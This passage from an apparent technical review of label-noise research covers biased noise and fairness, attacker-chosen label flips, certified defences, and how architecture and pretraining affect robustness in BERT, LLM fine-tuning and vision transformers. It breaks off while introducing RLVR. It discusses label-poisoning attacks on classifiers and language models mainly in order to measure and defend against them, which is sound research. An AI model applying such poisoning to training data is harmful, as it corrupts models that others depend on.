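AUC falls further than accuracy partly because many of the datasets are unbalanced. In six of the 15, the rarer class makes up less than 13% of the training examples, and in the sepsis dataset only about 1.2%. A model that never predicts sepsis classifies about 98.8% of patients correctly, but its AUC is 50% because it doesn't distinguish patients with sepsis from those without it.

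When a class is rare, random flips can make most of its labels wrong. If 30% of sepsis labels flip, 30% of the patients without sepsis are marked "sepsis", and they vastly outnumber the real cases. Fewer than 3% of the records marked "sepsis" are then correct. A model trained on them may rank patients much worse than before, yet its accuracy will hardly change if it still predicts "no sepsis" for nearly everyone.

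Given the class ratios, always predicting the more common class would give an average accuracy of about 78.5% over the 15 datasets. The SVM's accuracy of 78.11% at high noise is no better than that, although its AUC of 71.83% shows that it can still rank examples to some extent. CatBoost's accuracy lead over this baseline shrinks from 6.6 points to 5.1, a loss of 22%, while its AUC loses 15% of its lead over guessing. Relative to these baselines, accuracy falls at least as much as AUC, and its drop in the table looks small mostly because its baseline is high.

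### Errors concentrated in one group

To create biased noise, Jackson and colleagues picked one group in each dataset, such as poor people in a dataset on hypertension, and applied a noise rate of 30% within it. The errors went mostly in one direction. In the hypertension data, they changed only positive labels to negative, as might happen if poor patients with high blood pressure often go undiagnosed.

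They put the overall noise rate at about 7%, which is 30% of the average group's share of the data. The real rate may be lower in some datasets. In the hospital deaths dataset, the flips mostly change deaths to survivals, but only about 7.5% of patients died, so it is hard to see how 30% of a group's labels could have changed that way.

Even so, ResNet's AUC fell by 4.4% on average. Random noise reduced it by only 1.1% at rates of 10–20% and by 5.0% at rates of 30–40%. CatBoost's accuracy on the hypertension data also fell more steeply under biased noise than under random noise at the same overall rate.

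Suppose a patient's true chance of hypertension is p, and a model learns exactly how likely each patient is to be labeled hypertensive. If 30% of the labels are flipped at random, the model's estimate is 0.3 + 0.4p. This is above 50% exactly when p is, so the diagnosis doesn't change, and patients with a higher p still get a higher score. With enough data, random noise therefore wouldn't reduce accuracy or AUC.

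Biased label errors do harm however much data there is. Suppose 30% of positive labels among poor patients are wrongly changed to negative. If a patient's true chance of having the disease is p, the model estimates 0.7p for a poor patient and p for anyone else. With a 50% cutoff, it diagnoses a poor patient only if the true chance exceeds 71%. A poor patient with a true chance of 60% gets a score of 42% and ranks below a richer patient whose true chance is 45%.

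### Stable accuracy and unequal errors

Such errors can make a model much less fair without noticeably changing its accuracy, because they shift its decisions for one group. Jackson and colleagues used several measures of fairness, each a gap between two groups. Equality of opportunity compares the share of actual positives that the model finds in each group. Equalised odds also compares the rate of false alarms, and predictive parity compares how often a positive prediction is right.

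Their clearest example uses a dataset of 1.3 million people to predict unemployment. The added errors mark employed people in one racial group as unemployed. Accuracy stayed near 97%, but the MLP's gap in predictive parity grew by 700%. A gap between two percentages can't exceed 100 points, so the original gap was at most 12.5 points, and the increase may be less dramatic than 700% sounds. The results for logistic regression, a simple linear model, are more informative. Its gap in equality of opportunity rose from about 16 points to as much as 79.

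The accuracy of 97% means little here, since only 3.4% of the people in the training data are unemployed. A model that predicted that everyone was employed would be right 96.6% of the time. It would also have a gap of zero in equality of opportunity, because it would find none of the unemployed people in either group. The two transformers in the benchmark had gaps near zero before label noise was added, which Jackson and colleagues describe as near-perfect fairness, but these gaps could also mean that the models rarely predicted unemployment.

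AUC doesn't reliably reveal unfairness either. On datasets about income and public health insurance, ResNet became much less fair with almost no change in AUC. The reverse happened on a dataset about hospital deaths. Random noise can also cause unequal errors, as biased noise does. Randomly flipping 30% of labels nearly doubled an SVM's gap in equalised odds between colleges with many veterans and those with few, from 0.065 to 0.124. This is probably because random flips do more harm to the rarer class, which is not equally rare in both groups.

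Models designed for fairness gave limited protection, even though their developers specified which feature the errors depended on. The best of them, FairEG, lost 0.8% to 3.6% of its AUC, but its AUC was 24% below CatBoost's before any errors were added. Others did worse than ordinary boosted trees.

Label errors that depend on two features at once are even harder to notice, because an audit that checks one feature at a time could miss them. Jackson and colleagues corrupted labels only in the 6.5% of the college data where two conditions both held. Raising the noise rate in that group from 10% to 40% more than tripled the unfairness between veteran and non-veteran colleges.

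### The best run and the average run

FT Transformer withstood biased errors better than XGBoost, the most robust of the ordinary boosted trees. It reached a higher AUC on 10 of the 13 datasets that both could handle, and its AUC fell a third less on average.

These results come from each model's best tuning run. The standard deviation of accuracy between runs was 6.2% for FT Transformer and 2.0% for XGBoost, and FT Transformer's average run lost more accuracy than XGBoost's under both biased and random noise. As random label flips rose from 0 to 30%, the accuracy of FT Transformer's best run fell by 0.8%, while the average over all its runs fell by 2.2%.

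A developer with trustworthy validation labels can find the best run, and might reasonably choose the transformer. If the validation labels have the same bias as the training labels, boosted trees are the safer choice because their results depend less on picking the right run.

Jackson and colleagues suggest that the transformer's attention mechanism, which adjusts how much weight each feature gets, reduces the influence of corrupted inputs. They didn't test this, and one difficulty is that the inputs in their experiment are all correct. Membership of the targeted group helps to predict the recorded label, so nothing in the training data would teach a model to ignore it.

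### Wrong labels that look right

Biased noise depends on one or two known features. But in many datasets, the risk of an error depends on the whole input, as when annotators mislabel blurred photographs more often than sharp ones. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, created errors of this kind by blurring CIFAR-10 images or lowering their contrast. They had four trained models label the results, then gave each image the label from one of these models, picked at random. A dog in a low-contrast picture may become a black silhouette, which a model could easily mistake for a cat.

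They trained new networks on the original, clear images with these labels and compared the results with an older benchmark in which weak classifiers had labelled clear images. The table shows accuracy on clean test labels, averaged over three runs.

| Source of the wrong labels | Labels wrong | Ordinary training | Co-teaching | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak classifiers | 19.4 | 79.1 | 82.3 | 68.8 |
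| Artificial snow | 19.4 | 78.9 | 84.3 | 67.6 |
| Weak classifiers | 47.8 | 63.3 | 65.8 | 57.8 |
| Low contrast | 47.3 | 59.1 | 42.8 | 45.2 |
| Random pixel noise | 49.2 | 60.6 | 44.9 | 45.8 |

Like co-teaching, DivideMix looks for wrong labels among the examples that are hard for a network to fit. It splits the examples into low-loss and high-loss groups and discards the labels of the high-loss group. At about 19% noise, co-teaching beat ordinary training by 3 to 5 points. At nearly 50% noise, co-teaching still helped when weak classifiers had made the errors, but it did 16 points worse than ordinary training when the errors came from degraded images.

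The wrong labels are concentrated in a few classes. With pixel noise, the share of images labelled "frog" rose by 22 percentage points, and only 24% of those images were frogs. Islam and colleagues argue that many wrong labels are plausible for the degraded image and so become as easy to fit as right ones. A method that treats low loss as a sign that a label is right then keeps the wrong labels and may discard the right ones.

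That can't be the whole explanation, because the networks in the table never saw the degraded images. When networks were trained on the degraded images instead, co-teaching's accuracy barely changed with pixel noise (44.7% compared with 44.9%), but halved to 22.1% with low contrast. The pile-up itself may matter more, because once a network tends to predict "frog", every image labelled "frog" has a low loss, whether the label is right or wrong.

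The DivideMix results are less convincing. DivideMix did 15 points worse than ordinary training even with about 11% noise from weak classifiers, which suggests that something was wrong with its setup. Co-teaching failed only when about half of the labels were wrong, and errors at that level look little like human ones. Islam and colleagues found that mild degradation most closely matched how people disagree about these images, and co-teaching worked well in those conditions.

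### The worst case under a budget

Blurred photographs don't choose which labels to spoil, but an attacker can. The usual way to state the problem is to give the attacker a budget of r flips and assume the best possible use of it:

worst-case accuracy = the lowest clean accuracy that any change to at most r training labels can cause

Nobody can calculate the worst case by trying every option, because with 1,000 training examples and a budget of 100 flips, there are roughly 10¹⁴⁰ sets of labels to choose from. Testing a particular attack shows that the worst case is at least as bad as the damage that attack does, though another attack might do more. A mathematical proof can show that the worst case is no worse than a certain level.

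The attacker may also have a narrower goal, such as changing the prediction for one loan applicant. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues studied this case in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020). They trained a simple classifier on 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish, using features from a pretrained network. For more than 99% of the test images, flipping 23 or fewer training labels (at most 1.3%) was enough to change the prediction. They chose the flips separately for each test image, so no single set of 23 flips would change all of these predictions.

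### Training against a simulated attacker

*Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) proposes a defence called FLORAL, which trains an SVM in rounds. In each round, a simulated attacker flips the labels of some of the training points that most influence the SVM's boundary, and the SVM adjusts to the new labels. If the training data already contains poisoned labels, the simulated attacker sometimes flips them back. In tests on artificial data, this undid 25% to 35% of the real attack.

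The FLORAL paper measures robust accuracy, which is clean accuracy after training on poisoned labels. On an artificial dataset of 500 training points in two interlocking crescents, FLORAL scored 91.7% with 15% of the labels flipped, compared with 82.3% for an ordinary SVM. With 25% flipped, the scores were 76.8% and 71.7%.

The more realistic test used IMDB film reviews. FLORAL and an ordinary SVM each learned to classify the reviews from RoBERTa's embeddings. The last column gives the results for RoBERTa trained on the poisoned labels in the usual way.

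| Labels flipped | FLORAL | Ordinary SVM | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.1 | 91.1 | 91.1 |
| 10% | 90.4 | 90.4 | 90.3 |
| 25% | 89.0 | 88.9 | 86.1 |
| 30% | 88.0 | 87.9 | 83.6 |
| 35% | 87.1 | 86.6 | 80.5 |
| 40% | 86.4 | 85.8 | 77.2 |

Bal and colleagues emphasise FLORAL's lead over RoBERTa of up to 9.2 points. But the ordinary SVM leads RoBERTa by 8.7 points without any adversarial training. Nearly all of the benefit therefore comes from putting an SVM on top of RoBERTa's features, and FLORAL adds about half a point. The features may also have given both SVMs an unfair advantage, because they seem to come from a RoBERTa trained on the original labels. If so, the SVMs indirectly benefited from correct labels that the RoBERTa in the last column never had.

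None of these figures is close to a worst case. In a balanced two-class dataset, an attacker who can flip more than a quarter of the labels can give most of one class the wrong label. A model trained on these labels without correction will then assign nearly every example to the other class and be right about half the time. Bal and colleagues chose the flips by a fixed rule, using a model trained on clean data, so the attack didn't adapt to the defence. They acknowledge that FLORAL may do worse against other attacks, though it also held up against three from earlier papers.

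### An attack that was random noise

Some studies describe random flips as an attack. Bhargava and Stamp (2025), in *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack*, compared ten classifiers that sort malicious software into seven families. They flipped between 10% and 100% of the training labels in each family but, like Mishra and colleagues, picked them at random. An attacker who chose which labels to flip could do more damage with the same number of flips.

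The SVM's accuracy hardly changed until more than 60% of the labels were wrong. An MLP did slightly better, and GBM, one of the three boosted-tree models, was similarly robust. The other two, XGBoost and LightGBM, lost accuracy steadily from the start, as did the random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

With seven families and evenly spread errors, the right label remains the most common until about 86% of the labels are wrong, so withstanding 60% noise is less remarkable than it sounds.

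Bhargava and Stamp rank the random forest as the least robust model and recommend considering robustness when choosing a classifier. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) found nearly the opposite. On two datasets of small images, handwritten digits and clothing, flipping up to 20% of the labels lowered a random forest's accuracy by at most 0.75 points, while a linear SVM and logistic regression lost much more. *Fault Lines* and the earlier comparison of SVMs with C4.5 trees also found SVMs fragile. Bhargava and Stamp's malware result is the exception, and the type of SVM or its settings may explain it. A robustness ranking from one dataset is a poor guide to the ranking on another.

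### Predictions with a guarantee

Tests of particular attacks can't rule out a better one. A certificate can, because it proves that no set of up to a stated number of flips would change a given prediction. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, give a method whose proof is short:

1. Divide the training examples into k separate parts without looking at their labels.
2. Train one classifier for each part. It may use all of the inputs, but only the labels in its own part.
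3. Let the k classifiers vote on each new input.

A flipped label affects only one part, so it can change at most one vote. At worst, that vote moves from the winning class to the runner-up and narrows the lead by two. The prediction is therefore safe against

guaranteed flips = (winner's votes − runner-up's votes) / 2

rounded down, with a small adjustment for how the method breaks ties. If 700 of 1,000 classifiers vote "cat" and 150 vote "dog", no set of 275 flips can make "dog" win outright. The guarantee holds for any attack, including one designed with full knowledge of the method.

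The certificate also applies if the attack has already happened. A developer who trains on poisoned labels and gets a certificate of 275 knows that the original labels would have led to the same prediction, provided the attacker changed no more than 275 of them. But the certificate doesn't guarantee that the prediction is correct, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test examples whose predictions are both correct and certified against r flips. This is a lower bound on worst-case accuracy.

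Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 600 label flips on MNIST (1% of the training labels) and more than 300 on CIFAR-10 (0.6%). An earlier method by Rosenfeld and colleagues, which calculates how a linear classifier would vote if many of its training labels were flipped at random, did so against fewer than 200 flips on MNIST and 175 on CIFAR-10. On the photographs of dogs and fish, however, the Rosenfeld method kept a certified accuracy of 81.3% against 23 flips, which were enough to change almost any prediction of the undefended classifier.

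The guarantee lowers ordinary accuracy because each classifier learns from few labels. With 1,000 parts, each CIFAR-10 classifier is trained on only 50 of the 50,000 labels. On MNIST, the method with its guarantee against 600 label flips was about 93% accurate, while a simple network trained normally can exceed 98%.

The proof is also too cautious, because it assumes that a single flip can always change a classifier's vote. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculated how many flips each classifier could withstand. With one type of classifier on CIFAR-10, they certified half of the correct predictions against 219 flips using 10 parts, compared with 173 flips using 1,000 parts. Both figures are below the 300 flips that Levine and Feizi had reached with other classifiers. They also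 certified some predictions against up to 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels, without dividing the data. Mohgaonkar and colleagues' calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks and approximate for real ones.

These budgets suit an attacker who controls a few hundred labels. The biased noise in *Fault Lines* affected about 7% of the labels. In a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, that would be 3,500 labels, far more than any of these certificates covers.

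## How architecture and pretraining change the effect of noise

The same label errors can badly degrade one network and barely affect another. The cause might be the architecture (the arrangement of a network's layers and connections) or pretraining, which is training on other data before training on the noisy labels. It might also be how well the architecture suits the task, in which case no architecture is robust in general.

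Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?*, argue that a network's robustness depends on how well its architecture matches the task. They also argue that accuracy is a poor measure of robustness, because a network trained on noisy labels can give wrong answers and still have learned most of what the task requires.

### Predictive power

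A network turns each input into a series of lists of numbers, one per layer, and its last layer converts the final list into an answer. Li and colleagues test whether that list, called a representation, holds the information needed for the right answer:

1. Train the network on the noisy labels.
2. Freeze it, and collect its representations of a small set of examples with correct labels.
3. Fit a linear model, which can only take weighted sums, to predict the correct labels from those representations.
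4. Test the linear model on new examples.

The result is the network's predictive power. Formally, it is an expected loss,

P = E[ℓ(f(x), L(h(x)))]

where f(x) is the true label of input x, h(x) is its representation, L is the linear model and ℓ is the loss function. A lower P is better, but for images Li and colleagues report the linear model's accuracy, so there a higher figure is better.

Their most extreme result comes from CIFAR-100. They relabeled 80% of the training images in each class as the next class, then trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, with DivideMix, the method that discards the labels of high-loss examples. The network's clean accuracy was 0.2%, which is worse than guessing. A linear model fitted to its representations with 50 correct labels per class reached 76.1%, compared with 77.1% for the same network trained in the ordinary way on correct labels.

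So the network had learned to tell the classes apart but assigned the wrong name to nearly all of them. Measured by clean accuracy, this is total failure, although correcting the list of names would have fixed most of it. This kind of noise is unusually easy to undo because four in five labels in each class are wrong in the same way.

### The alignment hypothesis

An architecture is well aligned with a task if each part of the network can learn one step of the task from few examples. To define this precisely, Li and colleagues split the network into n modules and the task into n steps. Let Mⱼ be the number of examples that module j needs to learn step j to a given precision with a given probability. Then

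alignment = the largest of M₁, …, Mₙ

and a smaller number means a better match.

Suppose the task is to find the largest number of connections any point has in a graph, which is a set of points with connections between some of them. The steps are to count each point's connections and take the maximum. A network that already sums over each point's neighbours and then takes a maximum has very little left to learn.

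Li and colleagues hypothesize that a network better aligned with the true task will have higher predictive power after training on noisy labels. They also expect that when the errors follow a pattern, a network well aligned with them will learn worse representations. They prove the hypothesis for cases in which the true and wrong labels depend on the same features of the input, as in class-conditional noise. The proof assumes that the network's modules are trained one after another, whereas developers normally train them together.

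The alignment number is available only for artificial tasks, because nobody can write down the steps for a task like recognising a cat. Without known steps, the definition reduces to the number of examples the whole network needs. For photographs, the hypothesis is therefore that networks which learn a task from fewer correct examples also learn better representations from noisy ones. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why a network suits a task.

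### Graph networks

Li and colleagues first tested networks that take graphs as input. They trained the networks on 10,000 graphs with 20 to 40 points each and tested them on graphs with 50 to 70 points.

For the task of finding the most connected point, the training labels were the correct answers plus random amounts. The well-aligned network was still accurate when these amounts averaged zero, but it made large errors when they averaged 10. A linear model fitted with 10% clean labels then brought the average error below 5%. The network had probably learned the right answer plus about 10, and a linear model can easily subtract 10.

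In a harder test, each point carried numbers and the task was to find the largest one. The wrong labels gave the largest number of connections instead, so they followed a rule that a network could learn. Li and colleagues compared a network that ignores connections, one that is well aligned with the true task, and one that is better aligned with the wrong rule. At high noise rates, all three had large errors. The linear model cut the error about tenfold for the network that ignores connections and about a thousandfold for the one well aligned with the true task, but hardly at all for the one better aligned with the wrong rule.

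The network that ignores connections scored well after training on noisy labels, but this doesn't show that it learned anything from them. In a separate check, Li and colleagues fitted linear models to the representations of untrained networks. For this network the error was about 0.00005%, so its representations contained the answer before any training.

### Photographs and a pink pixel

On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues compared a four-layer MLP, which isn't designed around how images are laid out, with convolutional networks, which scan for local patterns. They replaced some labels with random ones, a tenth of which were correct by chance. The "linear" columns give the accuracy of a linear model fitted to the DivideMix network.

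| Labels wrong | MLP, ordinary | MLP, DivideMix | MLP, linear | ResNet-18, ordinary | ResNet-18, DivideMix | ResNet-18, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 51.8 | 62.2 | 38.6 | 84.4 | 95.7 | 96.0 |
| 45% | 41.0 | 55.2 | 38.6 | 58.5 | 94.4 | 94.8 |
| 72% | 32.5 | 34.4 | 38.8 | 27.3 | 92.9 | 93.5 |
| 81% | 25.6 | 28.1 | 38.2 | 17.2 | 75.4 | 83.8 |

With ordinary training, the MLP loses accuracy more slowly than ResNet-18 and is 5 to 8 points ahead at the two highest noise levels, so it seems more robust. But Li and colleagues trained every network until it fitted nearly all of its labels, and ResNet-18's accuracy stays within 4 points of the share of correct training labels (82, 55, 28 and 19%), as one would expect from a network that memorises its labels. With a method that limits memorisation, ResNet-18 beats the MLP by 33 to 59 points.

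They also built a task that suits the MLP by colouring one pixel of each CIFAR-10 image pink and making its position the label. Both networks can learn this perfectly, but the MLP needs far fewer examples. The wrong labels were the original classes, such as "cat", which the convolutional network is good at learning. With 75% noise and ordinary training, the MLP was 60% accurate and the convolutional network 27%. The linear models fitted after DivideMix training scored 100% for the MLP and 15% for the convolutional network.

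The order of the two architectures therefore depends on the task, which is good evidence against any general ranking of architectures. But predictive power may not measure what a network has learned from noisy labels. When every training label was the object's class and none gave the pixel's position, a linear model could still recover the position from the MLP 99.7% of the time. The MLP must have kept this information from the input, since it couldn't have learned it from the labels. The convolutional network tends to lose it because it averages over all positions near its end. The MLP's linear scores on ordinary CIFAR-10 have a similar problem, since they stay near 38.5% while the network's own accuracy falls from 62% to 28%.

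Measuring predictive power also requires correct labels, amounting to 10% of the training set in most of these experiments. A developer who has them can use the linear model as the classifier. On Clothing-1M, the photo dataset with real label errors, Li and colleagues raised a DivideMix network's accuracy from 74.8% to 80.5% by retraining it with 50,000 checked labels.

### Why BERT memorises late

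Li and colleagues compared architectures but did not test the effect of pretraining. For language models, Tänzer and colleagues found that pretraining on text changes when memorisation starts. They divide BERT's training on noisy labels into three phases:

- In the fitting phase, BERT quickly learns the common patterns.
- The settling phase is BERT's long plateau, during which it almost never gives the recorded label for a mislabelled word.
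- In the memorisation phase, BERT learns the wrong labels a few at a time, and its validation score falls.

More noise shortens the settling phase. The phase disappears if BERT starts from random parameters instead of pretrained ones, with the same architecture. That version fits wrong labels steadily from the start and reaches lower scores overall. This is the clearest evidence that BERT's resistance to wrong labels comes mostly from pretraining.

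Pretraining doesn't always have this effect. Tänzer and colleagues also trained a convolutional network that had been pretrained on ImageNet photographs on noisy CIFAR-10 labels, using BERT's optimiser and settings. It started to memorise immediately. Those settings may not have suited it, so the difference between text and images is less certain than the difference between the two versions of BERT.

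Architecture may matter more than pretraining for forgetting. A training example counts as forgotten when the model gets it right after one pass through the data and wrong after the next. On news text, an LSTM forgot 78% of the examples it had learned, BERT without pretraining forgot 10%, and pretrained BERT forgot 3%. Most of the gap between the LSTM and pretrained BERT therefore remains without pretraining. But the LSTM was also smaller, with about 30 million parameters to BERT's 110 million, and used a different loss function.

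BERT's resistance to wrong labels also makes it worse at learning rare classes, because a few examples of a rare class look much like a few wrong labels. In the same news data, it needed about 25 sentences containing a class before it predicted that class at all, and about 100 to predict it reasonably well.

### Labels written by rules

Tänzer and colleagues used only random errors and a clean validation set. In *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022) stopped training at the highest accuracy on noisy validation labels. They also added two collections of news headlines, in Yorùbá and Hausa, with labels from automatic rules, whose errors are not random. One rule labels a headline "Africa" if it contains a name from a list of African countries and capitals.

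The table shows accuracy on correct test labels, averaged over five or ten runs. AG-News has four news topics.

| Data | Wrong labels | Trained on correct labels | Noisy labels, stopped early | Noisy labels, trained to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 40%, random | 94.4 | 92.4 | 84.5 |
| AG-News | 70%, random | 94.4 | 85.5 | 43.8 |
| IMDB | 40%, random | 94.0 | 85.9 | 65.1 |
| Yorùbá | 33%, rules | 74.5 | 64.7 | 63.9 |
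| Hausa | 50%, rules | 83.6 | 47.0 | 47.0 |

Early stopping raises accuracy by 21 points on IMDB and 42 on AG-News at 70% noise, but does not help on Hausa. BERT's accuracy in Hausa and Yorùbá is also within 3 points of the share of correct training labels, which is roughly what a model would score if it learned the labelling rules instead of the topics.

The losses fit this explanation. When training stopped on AG-News with 70% random noise, a wrong label had a higher loss than a correct one in about 96% of pairs. The figure was 77% for Yorùbá and 65% for Hausa. Zhu and colleagues suggest that rule-based errors are easier to fit because they depend on the text.

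However, other differences confound this comparison. AG-News has 108,000 training examples and the Hausa set has 2,045, and Zhu and colleagues used a multilingual version of BERT for the two African languages. In the Hausa data, wrong labels also outnumber right ones in one class, "Nigeria". Random flips on the same headlines would have isolated the effect of the rules. Chong and colleagues made that kind of comparison on tweets and found that human errors did more harm than random ones.

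Zhu and colleagues also tried four methods for handling noise, including co-teaching and a table of the exact error rates for each class. They conclude that none of these methods improved BERT's best accuracy in any setting, but their figures show some gains. The table of error rates added 4 points on AG-News when 45% of the labels in each class moved to one other class, and co-teaching added more than 3 points on IMDB at 40% noise. Both methods had access to the true error rates, which a developer would have to estimate. On Hausa, where BERT most needed help, no method beat ordinary training, and co-teaching did 15 points worse.

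### Why the 2022 studies disagree

Mishra and colleagues concluded in the same year that transformers are less robust than older text classifiers. Much of the disagreement comes from how long BERT trained. On IMDB, Zhu and colleagues' BERT scored 92.1% with 20% of the labels wrong and 85.9% with 40% wrong when they stopped training early, but 86.3% and 65.1% when they trained it to the end. Interpolating to 30% noise gives about 89% with early stopping and 76% without. Mishra and colleagues' BERT-base reached at most 80.4% at that noise level. If that figure is from IMDB, their model had probably memorised some of the wrong labels, which its train–validation gap also suggests.

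The studies also asked different questions. Tänzer and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues measured how much BERT loses, while Mishra and colleagues tested whether it loses more than an LSTM. By the same rough estimate, the early-stopped BERT would lose about 5 points at 30% noise, while the 2022 LSTMs lost 3.3 to 4.5. The LSTMs may therefore still lose slightly less accuracy, although BERT would be about 6 points more accurate after the loss. MRAP turned a modest difference of this kind into a large one.

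Noise type can't explain the contradiction, because the studies on both sides mostly flipped labels at random, but it does limit how far either conclusion applies. The Hausa result suggests that BERT's small losses under random noise may not carry over to labels generated by a script.

### Fine-tuning larger language models

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* extends these tests to models that generate text. It covers GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Qwen2 (500 million) and Llama-2 (7 billion), all far weaker than current models. Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on a particular task, and the tasks here were judging whether reviews are positive, answering questions about a passage, and translating English into French.

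The study compared wrong labels with typing errors and grammatical errors in the input. A wrong label was an answer from another example in the question task, and a sentence from another example in the translation task. The table gives accuracy for reviews, F1 for questions and BLEU for translation. F1 here measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, and BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation. The test data was always clean.

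| Task | Model | Clean training data | 40% wrong labels | 40% with typing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | GPT-2 | 91.3 | 75.5 | 90.9 |
| Reviews | Qwen2 | 94.4 | 57.7 | 94.2 |
| Reviews | Llama-2 | 94.1 | 85.1 | 94.1 |
| Questions | GPT-2 | 35.5 | 31.6 | 44.0 |
| Questions | Qwen2 | 68.0 | 49.7 | 69.6 |
| Questions | Llama-2 | 85.7 | 73.9 | 83.7 |
| Translation | GPT-2 | 5.1 | 1.8 | 4.8 |
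| Translation | Qwen2 | 44.8 | 42.7 | 44.5 |
| Translation | Llama-2 | 52.0 | 50.4 | 52.0 |

Wrong labels did more damage than typing errors in every row. Typing and grammatical errors both had little effect. In the two larger models, translation suffered least of all the tasks, perhaps because unrelated French sentences have no pattern that could compete with the correct translation. In a two-class task, by contrast, every mislabeled positive review gets the same wrong label.

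On reviews, Qwen2 lost 37 points and GPT-2, a quarter of its size, lost 16, so the study's claim that noise affected smaller models more in reviews and translation isn't quite right for reviews. Single runs also can't settle whether smaller models are more affected. Three further runs of Llama-2 on reviews with 40% wrong labels, differing only in random seed, scored 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%, a wider spread than any difference between models in the table. The third run scored well below chance, so it had either learned the inverted rule or stopped producing valid answers.

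The label flips in the main results may not have been random. In a separate test, GPT-2 scored 82.3% with random flips and 75.5% with flips of examples chosen for their influence on training. The main results also give 75.5%, so they appear to use the chosen flips. If so, they show the effect of something closer to label poisoning than to careless annotation.

The study compared the internals of each noisy model with those of a model fine-tuned on clean data. Attention, the mechanism that sets how much each word draws on the others, changed little. The representations changed more, usually in the later layers, which hold most of the information about the task. The study measured the change in representations with a similarity score that is 1 if two models arrange the examples in the same relative positions. Clean models with different seeds scored at least 0.89, while noisy models scored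 between 0.11 and 0.42.

Accuracy doesn't capture part of this change. For Qwen2 on reviews at 40% noise, the similarity in the last layer was 0.26 for examples whose predictions had changed and only 0.61 for those whose predictions had stayed the same. But a changed representation isn't necessarily worse. Li and colleagues' linear test, with correct labels, would better show whether the later layers had lost information or only rearranged it.

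### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats them somewhat like words. Several studies report that vision transformers resist label noise better than convolutional networks, but most of these studies changed other things along with the architecture.

*GCI-ViTAL* (Mots'oehli and Baek, 2025) compared the two architectures in active learning, where a program chooses which examples people should label next. The vision transformers did better with every selection strategy, particularly under noise. But they had been pretrained on clean ImageNet labels, and Mots'oehli and Baek give another reason for the advantage, which is that a smaller share of the transformer's parameters was free to change, leaving less room to memorise wrong labels. Mots'oehli and Baek also deliberately skipped extensive tuning.

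Model size also confounds comparisons between architectures. *EReLiFM* (2025) tested a method for noisy labels on photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Replacing ResNet-18 with a vision transformer that has roughly seven times as many parameters raised the method's score by 5.6 to 8.9 points in three noise conditions and by 0.2 points at 80% random noise.

*Investigating the Robustness of Vision Transformers against Label Noise* (2024) better separates the effects of pretraining and architecture. On medical images with randomly flipped labels, vision transformers without pretraining did worse than ResNet-18 when both used methods for handling noisy labels. Pretraining on unlabeled images made the transformers much more robust. Larger transformers were more likely to overfit, so the size advantage in the other study may not hold generally.

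Differences in training length can also make one model look much more robust than another. In *A Topological Signature of Learning under Noisy Labels* (2026), a small vision transformer's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 72.7% to 60.4% at the highest noise setting, where apparently about 43% of the labels were wrong. Li and colleagues' ResNet-18 fell from 95.0% to 58.5% at a similar rate of random noise. But the transformer trained for only 50 passes, and its accuracy on noisy data was still rising at the end, whereas ResNet-18 had trained until it memorised its labels.

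### Comparisons on equal terms

A learning rate that suits one architecture may be bad for another, so equal settings don't guarantee a fair test. Li and colleagues used a rate ten times higher for convolutional networks than for MLPs on CIFAR-10, which is reasonable, but they don't report tuning both architectures the same amount.

Equal training time can also favour one architecture. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compared MLPs and transformers on artificial data where the label depends on whether certain bits contain an odd or even number of ones. Some of these patterns predicted the label only part of the time. Transformers handled unreliable patterns better, while MLPs were better at learning complex ones that were hard to find. Under a fixed training budget, more distinct examples sometimes made transformers less accurate, because they learned more slowly. A larger budget reduced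 this effect but didn't remove it, so a ranking at one budget may not hold at another.

Tests that keep the architecture the same are easier to interpret. Tänzer and colleagues' comparison of two versions of BERT supports the claim that pretraining on text delays the memorisation of random errors. In the 2026 language-model study, fine-tuning all of GPT-2's parameters gave 75.5% at 40% noise, while training a small set of added parameters gave 73.9%. Limiting the number of trainable parameters therefore didn't help in this test, although the study cites earlier work in which it did.

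No study seems to have compared convolutional networks and vision transformers on images with real label errors while giving both equal tuning and comparable pretraining. Ma and colleagues had suitable medical data but used one convolutional network, ResNet-50, for every method. Many developers now freeze a pretrained vision model and train only a small classifier on its representations, and *Rethinking Noise-Robust Training for Frozen Vision Foundation Models* (2026) reports that almost nobody has studied label noise in that setting. Until such studies exist, a developer choosing between a convolutional network and a transformer has better reason to compare their pretraining and test both on a small set of correctly labeled images than to rely on a general ranking.

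## Reinforcement learning of language models on wrong answers

Fine-tuning on labelled examples pushes a language model towards every recorded output, right or wrong. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own answers, and a program rewards those that match a recorded answer. Wrong recorded answers are therefore label noise, but one can mislead the model only if the model sometimes gives that answer.

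Researchers have disagreed since 2025 about how many wrong answers a language model can tolerate during reinforcement learning. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how they made the answers wrong, and in one case from whether the answers were actually wrong.

### How a wrong answer key affects training

The Chinese company DeepSeek popularised RLVR with its R1 model. Training usually repeats four steps:

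1. The model writes a group of answers to one question, for example 16.
2. A checker gives a reward of 1 to each answer that matches the recorded one and 0 to the rest.
3. An algorithm called GRPO turns the rewards into advantages by comparing each answer with its group: advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.
4. The algorithm makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

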